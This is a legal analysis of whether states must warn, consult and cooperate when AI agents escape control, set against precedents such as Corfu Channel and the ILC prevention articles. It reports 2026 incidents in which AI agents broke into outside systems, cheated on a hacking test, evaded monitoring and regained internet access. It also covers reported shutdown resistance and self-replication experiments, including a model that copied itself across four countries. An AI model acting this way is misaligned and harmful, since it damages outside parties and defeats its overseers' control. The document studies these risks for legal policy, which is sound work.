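# Duties of states to notify, consult and cooperate when AI activity escapes control

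## Uncontrolled AI activity and the basics of state duties

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now run it as *agents*, programs that receive a goal, plan their own steps and carry them out on computers and networks, often for hours, without a person approving each step. During 2026, these agents broke into systems belonging to outsiders, including an American software company, a German website and an Australian government portal. When an agent running in one country does damage in another, the first country's government may have a duty to warn the second, discuss what to do and help limit the damage. No treaty sets out these duties for AI, so lawyers have to derive them from older rules, many of them unwritten, on matters such as river pollution and nuclear accidents.

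*Uncontrolled AI activity* is action by an AI system that its operator did not authorize and cannot reliably stop. The *state of origin* is the state under whose jurisdiction or control the activity takes place. An *affected state* is one that the activity harms or is likely to harm. *Transboundary harm* is harm that crosses from the state of origin into an affected state.

Activity must meet both parts of the first definition to count as out of control. If a criminal orders an agent to rob a bank, the criminal has authorized what it does, so the agent is not out of control and ordinary cybercrime law covers the case. An agent that deletes the wrong folder but stops at the first command was never out of control either. The best-documented incident of 2026 does qualify, because the operator had not noticed the activity and so could not stop it.

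### Break-ins, shutdown resistance and self-replication

In a break-in, an agent working on a task enters an outside system it has no permission to use. Once somebody notices, the operator can end the break-in by shutting the agent down. Shutdown resistance is harder to handle because the agent keeps running after its operator tries to stop it. In self-replication, the agent copies itself to new machines, possibly in different countries. Each copy runs independently, so shutting down one does not stop the others.

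Break-ins outside the laboratory are well documented publicly, but the evidence of shutdown resistance is less concrete. According to the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, a United Nations panel of 40 scientists and other experts found in a preliminary report of July 2026 that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down.

The evidence on self-replication comes mostly from experiments, and the results have changed quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on RepliBench, its set of tests for the skills that self-replication requires. The models did best at obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and to keep their access. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a note on AISI's findings by the law firm CMS, reports that AISI had no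 evidence at that point of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

By the following spring, AI models had become much better at installing copies. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed models to break into a server and set up a working AI agent there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs. Opus 4.5, from November, succeeded in 6 of 37, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 29 of 36. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded in 47 runs, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36. These counts exclude runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

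The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so instead of copying themselves they installed Qwen, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and one small enough to run on a single processor succeeded in a third of its runs. The researchers then started that model on a machine in Canada with one instruction and left it alone. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy produced another in Finland, and the Finnish copy produced one in India, all within 2 hours and 41 minutes. In a real escape, Canada would have had less than three hours to warn anyone, and in that time the United States would have gone from being an affected state to being a second state of origin.

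The conditions favored replication because the researchers told the models to replicate, and each target had one easily exploited flaw and no defenses. The experiment therefore tested whether models can replicate, not whether they would try without being told to. On the second question, Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which over half of the models tested attempted to replicate when put under operational pressure and given access to a group of servers.

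In October 2026, Anthropic reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models had completed the whole self-replication process in its own tests, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). The tests used simplified conditions, with some security steps removed. The company also warned that small models might be months away from copying themselves onto cheap household devices. "A replicator like this would be challenging to shut down," it said, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). In one experiment, the researchers ran a small model across 15 Android TV boxes.

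Critics replied that the tests were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and that none of this amounts to self-replication. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the exchange. The objection about simplification also applies to Air and colleagues, but the one about where the model ran does not, because each copy in their chain carried its own weights and needed nothing from the machine it came from.

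### The Hugging Face breach and other incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's August 26 account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
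| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; it later rebuilds the affected server and resumes testing |
| July 10–12 | Agents gain access to Hugging Face accounts, then to its servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, and investigators trace the activity to the Hugging Face breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and makes its own role public |

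The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and went looking for the answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face reported access to several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and said it had found no sign of tampering with its public models, according to Scientific American. OpenAI (2026) added in a July 28 update that the agents also used accounts on four other services. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later counted roughly 700 agents attacking Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

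Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. OpenAI's alarm went off three days after Hugging Face had gone public. On July 16, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), Hugging Face told US law enforcement that an attacker had used an AI agent against it. It did not know the source until OpenAI identified it five days later. A warning can be useful even after the victim has seen the damage, because the side where the activity began may be the only one able to explain it.

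The episode also came close to shutdown resistance, because agents regained internet access and set up a new message board on July 8, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the server. But staff had restarted the tests themselves without understanding what the agents had been doing, so the episode was more a failed repair than a refusal to obey an order to stop.

The breach is a weak example of transboundary harm because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States. A better example is an earlier incident, in the spring of 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. The public learned of it only in September. The international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem lists this case, together with four at Anthropic, in EJIL:Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*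 (2026). An Anthropic model had hacked three companies during training, and on September 9 Anthropic reported a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence: 'rogue' agent incidents heighten calls for greater oversight* reports that Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool to block escape attempts, and that Meta disclosed a similar incident.

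GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of these events from AI companies, the breached firms, independent researchers and government evaluators. It does not list a formal warning from one government to another among these sources.

On September 21, the same UN panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about the Hugging Face breach. The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer rely on being able to steer, limit or shut off an autonomous AI system. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio said in the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that three conditions for such a loss had come together in a real system: a goal at odds with what people intended, the capability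 to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel saw a lapse in basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

The panel concluded that a local failure could spread across national borders. It also concluded that no single country or organization sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is the practical reason for states to warn each other. The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations.

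Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats corporate misconduct as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary company liability. Their objection also bears on the duties of states. If the breach came from carelessness, a government could have prevented it with ordinary regulation, and would find it harder to plead that nobody could have known what to do.

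### Treaties, declarations and custom

International law binds states mainly through treaties and custom. A *treaty* is a written agreement that binds only the states that accept it. For example, the 1986 Early Notification Convention obliges its members to report nuclear accidents that may affect other countries, but it creates no duties for non-members or about software. *Customary international law* is unwritten and binds states generally, even if they have signed nothing. A *declaration*, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development, is neither a treaty nor customary law. Ignoring a declaration may have political consequences for a government, but it does not in itself break the law.

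A customary rule exists when states follow a general and consistent practice in the belief that the law requires it (*opinio juris*). The Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, refers to custom as evidence of "a general practice accepted as law".

The court's 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment shows how much the second element matters. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that custom obliged West Germany to divide the seabed along a line equally distant from each coast. Some states had drawn their boundaries that way, but the court rejected the argument, partly because nothing showed that those states had felt legally bound to do so. It noted that states do many things regularly out of courtesy or convenience, and that habit alone does not create law. By the same reasoning, a government that warns a neighbor about a runaway agent does little to establish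 a legal duty to warn if it acts as a favor, and more if it says it was legally obliged to.

State practice need not be universal or last a minimum period to support a customary rule. A state that objects openly while a rule is forming, and keeps objecting, can avoid being bound by it. Declarations can also help form a rule when states treat the text as a statement of existing law or begin to act as though it were binding. Incidents like those of 2026 are too recent to have produced much state practice, so any customary duty to warn about AI has to come from a broader existing rule.

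### Due diligence

International law does not normally treat the acts of a private company as acts of its government. When OpenAI's agents break into a foreign server, that alone does not make the break-in an act of the United States. But a government can be responsible for its own failure to exercise *due diligence*, the duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm to other states. Because this is a standard of conduct, a state that took reasonable care has met it even if the harm occurred. A state that ignored the risk can breach it even if its companies caused little harm.

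In the 2010 *Pulp Mills* case between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that reasonable care requires a state to adopt rules and be vigilant in enforcing them against both public and private operators. In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea added that the standard is stricter for riskier activities and can change with new scientific or technological knowledge.

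UK Human Rights Blog compares escaped AI to the nineteenth-century English case *Rylands v Fletcher*, in which water from a mill owner's reservoir ran through forgotten shafts into a neighbor's mine. The owner was held strictly liable, so he had to pay even though he did not know the shafts led there. Due diligence is closer to negligence, a milder standard that depends on what a careful person would have foreseen. The blog suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent in July if the flaw in its test environment was not reasonably evident, but that later escapes will be harder to excuse. By the same reasoning, a government that hosts AI laboratories could hardly claim that the next break-in was unforeseeable.

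If the government runs the system itself, the system's conduct would be the state's own. Van Benthem imagines a state's defensive AI mounting an operation against another country without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. The dispute would then shift to whether a breach of sovereignty requires intent.

### Notifying, consulting and cooperating

A state's duties once something has gone wrong are separate from its duty to prevent it, so a state that took every reasonable precaution may still have to warn other states.

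To *notify* is to pass on information, and one message can be enough. For example, a tenant whose washing machine is flooding the floor notifies the neighbor downstairs by telling them that water is coming through. OpenAI's message to Hugging Face on July 21 was a notification in this sense, though it was between companies, not states.

To *consult* is to ask for the other side's views before deciding and to take them seriously, without giving the other side a veto. For example, if a plumber needs to cut off the water to a whole building, a tenant might first ask a neighbor who has a baby to bathe whether the bath can wait an hour. Similarly, two governments might consult over whether to switch off a hijacked server at once or keep it running long enough to trace the agent.

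To *cooperate* is to act together. If an AI agent escapes control and is active in two countries, one government might order the operator to shut it down while the other has the agent's stolen passwords canceled, each doing the part that only it has the power to do.

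## Where the duty to warn comes from and whether it is customary law

The duty to warn another state of danger goes back to a dispute over naval mines, the International Court of Justice's first case. In 1949 the court held Albania responsible for the deaths of British sailors because Albanian officials had seen their ships approach a minefield and did not warn them. Treaties, declarations and later judgments have since applied similar duties to pollution, nuclear accidents and other hazards. Lawyers disagree about how far these duties bind a state that has not signed any of the treaties.

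### The Corfu Channel judgment

On October 22, 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the Corfu Channel, which separates the Greek island of Corfu from the mainland coast of Albania and Greece. They followed a lane that the Royal Navy had cleared of mines in 1944 and checked again in early 1945. In Albanian waters off the Bay of Saranda, the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine. The destroyer *Volage* took the *Saumarez* in tow, struck another mine, and still towed her back to Corfu. Britain's claim listed 44 dead and 42 injured, while the International Court of Justice's unofficial summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, gives 45 dead. Three weeks after the explosions, British minesweepers found 22 moored mines in the same lane.

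In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, for mine explosions in the Corfu Channel, although nobody ever established who laid the mines. Britain argued mainly that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's agreement, but the court found this unproven. It inferred from circumstantial evidence that Albania must have known about the mines, and Albania had warned no one. A state can therefore be responsible for keeping silent about a danger that someone else created. This makes the case useful for AI, where the source of the danger will usually be a private company.

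According to the court, Albania should have notified shipping in general that the minefield existed and warned the approaching warships that they were in immediate danger. A 1907 Hague convention on submarine mines contained a duty to notify, but it applied only in wartime, so the court relied on three general principles instead:

- **Humanity:** "elementary considerations of humanity", which the court called even more exacting in peace than in war.
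- **Navigation:** the freedom of maritime communication.
- **Territory:** every state's obligation not to allow its territory knowingly to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

The court cited no state practice for any of them. It had little need to, because Albania's counsel accepted that Albania would be responsible if it had known of the minelaying in time to warn ships. The parties disputed what Albania knew, and Judge Zoričić, who voted against the finding of responsibility, also objected to the proof of knowledge. The case is the most important precedent for a duty to warn, but neither side contested the duty, so the court never had to work out its limits.

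The court considered the possibility most favorable to Albania, that someone had laid the mines during the night before the explosions. A general notice to the shipping of all states would then have been difficult, perhaps impossible. But a lookout post reported the British squadron at about 1 p.m., and *Saumarez* hit a mine at 2:53 or 2:55. The Albanian authorities had almost two hours to signal the ships, and they attempted nothing. A state that learns of a danger late may have an excuse for not warning everyone, but it must still warn those already heading into it.

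The chain of copies in Air and colleagues' experiment showed that uncontrolled AI activity could leave about as much time. A government might not be able to alert every other government in under three hours, but if it could see which server the agent was heading for, it could call that server's operators.

The court fixed the compensation in a separate judgment, the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Assessment of the Amount of Compensation)* (1949). Albania denied that the court had the power to set an amount and stayed away from the hearing, so two experts from the Dutch navy checked the British figures for the ships. On December 15, 1949, by twelve votes to two, the court awarded everything that Britain had claimed:

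| Loss | Award |
|---|---|
| *Saumarez*, a total loss | £700,087 |
| Damage to *Volage* | £93,812 |
| Pensions, medical treatment and other costs of the deaths and injuries | £50,048 |
| Total | £843,947 |

The experts had valued *Saumarez* at slightly more, but the court would not award more than the claim. It also made Albania pay for all of the damage, although an unknown party had laid the mines and Albania's only proven fault was a failure to act. Albania paid nothing until 1996, when it paid $2 million under a settlement.

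The International Court of Justice ruled against Britain on one point, holding unanimously that its November 1946 minesweeping of the Corfu Channel violated Albanian sovereignty. Britain had swept the channel against Albania's express wishes, arguing that it had to secure the mines as evidence before somebody removed them. The Court treated Albania's failure to carry out its duties after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance but not a justification. A government that receives no warning about a runaway AI agent would face the same objection if it broke into foreign servers to collect the evidence itself.

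### The mines off Nicaragua

The International Court of Justice dealt with unannounced mines again in *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). It found that the US president had authorized a government agency to mine Nicaraguan ports. In early 1984, people paid by the agency laid mines in or near El Bluff, Corinto and Puerto Sandino. The United States gave shipping no official public warning before or afterwards.

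In *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the International Court of Justice held that laying mines in another country's waters in peacetime was unlawful in itself, and it treated the failure to warn as a further breach. The court started from the 1907 convention, which requires a state that lays mines, even in war, to give notice of the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. It concluded that a state that mines waters open to foreign ships and gives no warning breaches the humanitarian principles on which the convention rests. In support, it quoted the humanity principle from *Corfu Channel*.

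The International Court of Justice decided by fourteen votes to one that the United States had breached customary international law by not making the mines known. Even the American judge, Stephen Schwebel, who dissented from much of the judgment, voted with the majority on this point.

The 1986 judgment thus expressly based a duty to warn on customary law. The scope of that duty is less clear. *Duty to Notify an Impending Disaster on Earth and in Outer Space* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2025) reads the judgment as confirming that states must warn others in cases of danger. But the passage itself concerns only a state that laid mines in waters where foreign vessels have a right to be. A state that creates a hazard has a much clearer duty to warn than one that merely finds a hazard on its territory.

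### Sudden emergencies and planned activities

Outside the law of naval mines, warning duties developed mostly in environmental law. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains two. Under Principle 18, states "shall immediately notify" other states of natural disasters and other emergencies that are likely to have sudden harmful effects on those states' environment, and the international community must make every effort to help the affected states. Principle 19 requires states to give potentially affected states advance notice of, and relevant information about, activities that may have a significant adverse effect on the environment across a border, and to consult them early and in good faith.

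For example, suppose that both principles applied to software and that a laboratory planned to test how well an agent can hack. Principle 19 would require the laboratory's government to notify other countries before the test, because of the risk alone. Principle 18 would require it to notify them only if something went wrong, and then immediately. A government could therefore comply with Principle 19 by properly announcing the test, then breach Principle 18 by keeping quiet when the agent escaped.

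Both principles protect only the environment, and neither is binding in itself. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea does bind its roughly 170 parties. Under Article 198, a state that becomes aware that pollution has damaged or is about to damage the marine environment must immediately notify the states it thinks likely to be affected, as well as the competent international organizations.

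Article 198 applies wherever the pollution came from, whereas most warning duties fall only on the state of origin. If one country's coast guard spots oil from a second country's tanker drifting toward a third country, the first country has to report it.

### How the ILC prevention articles came about

The most complete set of rules is in the prevention articles of the International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of 34 legal experts who codify existing international law and propose ways to develop it. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) recounts the history of these articles. Pemmaraju led the drafting as the commission's special rapporteur.

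The commission took up the subject in 1978 because its work on state responsibility covered only wrongful acts. A lawful factory run with due care can still poison a river in the next country, and the commission had no rules for that case. The first rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, prepared an outline that included a duty to inform. He conceded that some people saw no rule in the variety of state practice, but he argued that one duty stayed constant. A state where a danger arises owes it to other states to contain the danger, if possible on terms agreed with them.

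Quentin-Baxter did not think that failing to inform should by itself give another state a right of action. His successor, Julio Barbosa, removed the provision saying so after criticism from inside and outside the commission, but still wanted redress to depend on actual harm. Under Barbosa's approach, a government that concealed an escaped AI agent would owe no redress if the agent did no damage.

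Another dispute was whether prevention ends when the accident happens. Barbosa proposed requiring states to make operators contain the harm afterwards, before it crossed a border. The commission declined to approve this in 1994 but approved it in 1995. By then it had separated prevention from the more contentious question of who pays. It completed the prevention articles in 2001 and principles on compensation in 2006.

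The final text has 19 articles. Like the Rio Declaration, it separates notice of a risk that an assessment has identified in advance (Article 8) from notice of an emergency (Article 17). In an emergency, the state of origin must notify any state likely to be affected, without delay and by the fastest means it has, and pass on all relevant information available. The articles cover only activities that cause harm through their "physical consequences", so they are obviously difficult to apply to software.

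The commission recommended that the General Assembly turn the articles into a treaty, but the Assembly has never done so. It took note of them in 2001 and commended them to the attention of governments in 2007, leaving their final form open. It has returned to that question every three years since. Some governments have asked for a convention. The United States has opposed one in these debates, arguing that much of the text is aspirational and does not describe existing law. That objection matters because most of the companies behind the 2026 incidents are American.

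The item was due to come back in the session that opened in September 2025. The Assembly's legal committee concluded its work for that session on June 2, 2026, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* (2026), and the articles are still a draft. They carry weight with lawyers, though. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a private association of international lawyers, cites them in the preamble to a recent resolution, alongside the advisory opinions of international courts. But a resolution by scholars is not state practice, and a government that ignores Article 17 breaks the law only if customary law contains the same rule.

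### Does custom require a warning?

Under *North Sea Continental Shelf*, a customary rule requires general practice and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires that practice. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice (1986) noted that this belief can show either in the conduct of the states that act or in the reactions of other states. It also held that a rule can survive violations if states treat them as breaches. A government's silence after an accident therefore does not by itself rule out a customary duty to warn, and what other governments said about the silence also matters.

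Treaties are the most abundant evidence in favor of the duty. Clauses requiring an emergency warning appear again and again, in nearly the same words:

| Treaty | Danger covered | Who must warn | Is the US a party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea Convention (1982) | Marine pollution | Any party that becomes aware of it | No |
| Early Notification Convention (1986) | Nuclear accidents | The party responsible for the facility or activity | Yes |
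| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) | Grave or imminent danger to biodiversity | The party where the danger originates | No |
| Industrial Accidents Convention (1992) | Chemical and other industrial accidents | The party where the accident occurs | No |
| Watercourses Convention (1997) | Emergencies on shared rivers | The party where the emergency originates | No |

These treaties are weak evidence of a general rule, even taken together. In 1969 the court considered states that had drawn equidistant boundaries. Many of them were parties to a convention on the subject, or soon would be, and the court drew no conclusion about custom from their conduct because they were presumably just applying the convention. Similarly, a government that reports a chemical spill under the Industrial Accidents Convention may be doing so only because the treaty requires it, so warnings that no treaty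 required would be better evidence of custom.

The clauses can also be read in two ways. States may be writing down the same underlying duty each time a new hazard attracts attention, or they may be accepting warning duties one hazard at a time because they do not recognize a general one. The second reading is harder to defend now that the court has found some of these duties in customary law. In 2015, in two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, it held that a state must notify and consult a neighbor if an environmental assessment confirms that the state's project risks significant transboundary harm. In 2022, in a case between Chile and Bolivia over the Silala river, it stated a similar customary duty for planned activities on shared waters.

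Those decisions concern planned activities, so they support Principle 19 more directly than Principle 18. But if custom requires a state to tell its neighbor about a dam that might fail, the case for also requiring notice once the dam is failing seems at least as good.

State practice is more mixed. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 fell on northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. As Dasgupta and Gupta point out, Canada based its claim partly on a treaty about space objects and partly on a general duty to prevent and reduce the harmful consequences of damage. Canada also complained that the Soviet Union had not notified it that the satellite was about to come down. That complaint is close to a statement of *opinio juris*, because it treated silence as a legal wrong. The Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars in 1981 but did not admit liability, so the case shows what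 Canada believed but leaves the Soviet view unclear.

Other accidents provide even weaker evidence that the duty to warn is customary law. Governments protested after the Soviet Union initially stayed silent about the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in 1986, but none brought a legal claim. In November 2005, an explosion at a chemical plant in northeastern China released benzene into the Songhua River, which flows toward Russia. China took more than a week to inform Russia, and its foreign minister then apologized to the Russian ambassador. The apology suggests that the Chinese government thought something had gone wrong, but not whether it thought it had broken the law or merely been a bad neighbor.

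The Rio Declaration and the ILC prevention articles cannot fill this gap by themselves. Both use the word "shall", but governments agree to strong language more easily when they know it does not bind them. Their support for the declaration in 1992 is therefore weak evidence of what they thought the law required.

The remaining objection is that *Corfu Channel* was about ships and sailors. The navigation principle has no obvious use on land. The humanity principle is strong where people may die, as they might if an agent shut down a hospital network or a power grid, but weaker when the agent steals passwords, and most of the publicly known break-ins of 2026 were of that kind. In such cases, a duty to warn would have to rest almost entirely on the territory principle. Its wording is broad enough to cover them, since it refers to the rights of other states without limiting them to life or shipping.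 But the court relied on all three principles together and never explained whether the territory principle alone would have required a warning.

There is enough evidence to conclude that a state must warn another when it knows of an imminent danger to life coming from its own territory. Two judgments support this duty, Albania conceded it, and no government has had much success arguing against it. The duty to warn of serious environmental emergencies also has a good claim to be customary law, mainly because of the treaties and the decisions on planned activities. A duty to warn of stolen data or hijacked accounts is a plausible extension of the territory principle, but a government could currently deny it without being obviously wrong.

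### States that know of a danger but are not its source

Suppose a British government laboratory discovers that an American company's agent is inside the network of a Brazilian bank. The United States is the state of origin and Brazil is the affected state. Britain is neither, but its government may be the only one that knows. Dasgupta and Gupta argue that a state in this position should have to warn. Their own examples are a state that detects signs of an earthquake about to strike another country, and one whose tracking network shows that two other states' satellites may collide.

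Their argument starts from *Corfu Channel*, in which Albania had to warn of mines because it knew about them, although it had not laid them. Knowing about the danger mattered more than causing it, and a third state can have that knowledge too. They also cite the growth of cooperation in international law since the UN Charter and the scale of modern disasters, which usually cross borders. They conclude that a third state's duty to warn is an "emerging norm". In their view, it should also be an obligation *erga omnes*, owed to the international community as a whole, so that any state could bring a claim against a government that failed to disclose a danger it knew about.

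The first step is the weakest. Knowledge was necessary for Albania's responsibility, but the mines were also in Albanian waters, and the territory principle concerns what a state allows on its own territory. In the example, Britain has allowed no harmful activity on its territory. Only the humanity principle applies equally well to a bystander, and the court did not consider bystanders, as Dasgupta and Gupta acknowledge.

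The appeal to *erga omnes* does not help much either. The concept comes from the court's 1970 *Barcelona Traction* judgment, which gave the bans on aggression and genocide as examples. It determines to whom a state owes an existing obligation. The benefit to all states is a good reason to create a duty to warn, and many governments might agree, but it does not prove that they have already created one.

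Cooperation has a similar problem. Dasgupta and Gupta quote the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, who thought that nations owe one another assistance but cannot compel it. They believe the law has developed since then, and cite the UN Charter, the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations and its 2024 Pact for the Future. But they accept that states have not agreed on what solidarity requires in practice, that no comprehensive treaty obliges third states to share information about disasters, and that states often share it without being obliged to.

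Some treaties put the duty to warn on whoever knows of the danger, as Article 198 does. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to immediately report anything they discover in space that could endanger astronauts. The main convention on safety at sea requires a ship's captain to report dangerous ice or drifting wrecks, and requires governments that receive such reports to pass them on. These rules show that a third-state duty is workable, but also that when governments wanted one, they wrote it into a treaty for a particular danger.

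Recent American practice shows that states can warn each other of danger without creating customary law. In January 2024 the United States warned Iran, with which it has no diplomatic relations, of a planned terrorist attack, and that March it warned Russia of another. Neither plot came from American territory, and friendship cannot explain the warnings because both states were adversaries. American officials attributed the warnings to a "duty to warn" policy, a domestic rule that requires intelligence agencies to alert the intended victims of killings and kidnappings, and did not say that international law required them. The policy also lets an agency stay silent if a warning would unduly endanger its sources or methods. Governments would probably insist on a similar exception before accepting any third-state duty to warn about AI.

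## Whether duties built for mines and pollution cover software

Naval mines and chemical spills injure people and destroy property, so the judges and diplomats who developed the duty to warn rarely had to ask what kinds of harm it covers. Software raises that question immediately, because most of the known break-ins of 2026 did no physical damage. Whether a government must warn other states about stolen data or a hijacked website depends on which rule applies.

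### The limit to "physical consequences"

The ILC prevention articles contain the most detailed warning duties, but Article 1 limits them to lawful activities that risk causing significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". International law does not prohibit building and testing AI agents, so the obstacle is the requirement that the consequences be physical. In the June 2001 draft of its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) explained that it included this requirement to keep the subject manageable. It did not want to cover harm from monetary, social or economic policy, such as the jobs that may be lost abroad when a large country raises interest rates.

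The draft commentary requires the activity itself to have a physical quality and the harm to result from that quality, not from an intervening policy decision. The commission's example was a stockpile of weapons. The articles cover the risk that the stockpile will blow up by accident, but not the risk that a government will use the weapons in a war, because somebody would first have to decide to use them.

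Uncontrolled AI activity fits this test better than ordinary hacking does. A hacker decides to attack, but when an agent breaks into a server that its operator never told it to touch, no person has made that decision, so the event looks more like the accidental explosion. The objection that the agent made the decision is weak, because the commission had in mind policy decisions, which governments make. A better objection is that code lacks a dangerous property like that of explosives, since a program can hurt people only if somebody has connected it to equipment that can. But this would exclude even an agent that crashed a train, which seems too strict for rules meant to cover hazardous activities in general.

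The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) also leaves room for new technology. The commission decided against listing hazardous activities, partly because technology would soon make the list out of date. And it accepted that a harmless activity can become hazardous, for example if an earthquake weakens a safe reservoir or scientists discover a flaw in a material that engineers had trusted. Similarly, a hacking test on a closed network that looked safe in 2024 might count as hazardous after the Hugging Face breach.

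### Which AI harms pass the test

Article 2 defines harm as harm to persons, property or the environment. Significant harm must be more than detectable and objectively measurable, but it need not be serious. The commission combined the probability of harm with its magnitude, so a small chance of disaster can count as much as a large chance of moderate damage.

An agent that disabled a foreign power grid in winter or stopped a hospital's equipment would almost certainly pass. A human decision may still come between the break-in and the damage. In 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and the company closed its own pipeline as a precaution. Sayapin, in *International Law for a Fragile World*, cites this as a cyber operation with immediate physical-world consequences. That seems right, because a precautionary shutdown is a normal reaction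 to a break-in rather than a policy decision.

Copying data, as when an agent copies a customer database, probably fails the test of physical consequences, because the original stays where it was and every machine keeps working. Financial loss is slightly more debatable because money is property, but a theft carried out by changing the numbers in a bank's records has no obvious physical consequence. On this reading, the prevention articles would not have required a warning about the credentials and datasets taken from Hugging Face even if the company had been based in another country.

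Lawyers disagree most about computers that stop working without physical damage. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, directed at Ukraine, spread around the world and cost multinational companies billions of dollars. It halted several port terminals run by the shipping company Maersk, which reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers even though the hardware was mostly undamaged.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies in cyberspace, addresses the same problem in its discussion of sovereignty. The experts, invited by a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia, agreed that loss of function can sometimes count as a violation even without physical damage, and that it does if physical parts need replacing. They could not agree on whether needing to reinstall the operating system, as Maersk did, is enough.

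### The territory principle and the rights of other states

The territory principle from *Corfu Channel* covers acts against any right of another state, not only acts that do physical damage. But an affected state that relies on this principle has to name the right that the agent violated.

The obvious candidate is sovereignty, a state's authority over its territory and government. As van Benthem notes in EJIL: Talk!, the Tallinn Manual recognizes two ways a state can violate another's sovereignty, by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with or taking over functions that belong to its government. The second matters a great deal for AI because an agent that altered tax or benefit records could disrupt a government function without damaging any equipment.

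States disagree about how much sovereignty protects them against cyber operations. France maintains that a foreign state violates its sovereignty merely by penetrating French computer systems. In 2024 the African Union similarly declared that it is unlawful for a state to access systems on another state's territory without authorization. The British government, by contrast, does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. In its view, a cyber operation that involves no force is unlawful only if it amounts to intervention, which requires coercion. An agent that steals passwords coerces nobody, so on the British view it would usually not violate the rights of the state whose systems it broke into.

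Another difficulty is that states owe respect for sovereignty to one another, but most escaped agents will belong to companies. Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, answer that the harmful act need not be a state's wrongful act and may well come from a private party. *Corfu Channel* supports them, because the court held Albania responsible without determining who had laid the mines. A sensible test would be whether the agent's conduct would have violated the other state's rights if a government had carried it out.

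Van Benthem asks whether a violation of sovereignty requires intent. The general law of state responsibility requires intent only where the particular rule does. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (International Law Blog, 2026) supports judging by effects instead, on the practical ground that the opacity and autonomy of AI make states of mind difficult or impossible to establish. The argument is persuasive, because a state could otherwise escape responsibility by using systems it does not understand. Intent matters less if the AI agent belongs to a company, since the state is then responsible only for its own lack of care.

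### Coco and Dias's patchwork of duties

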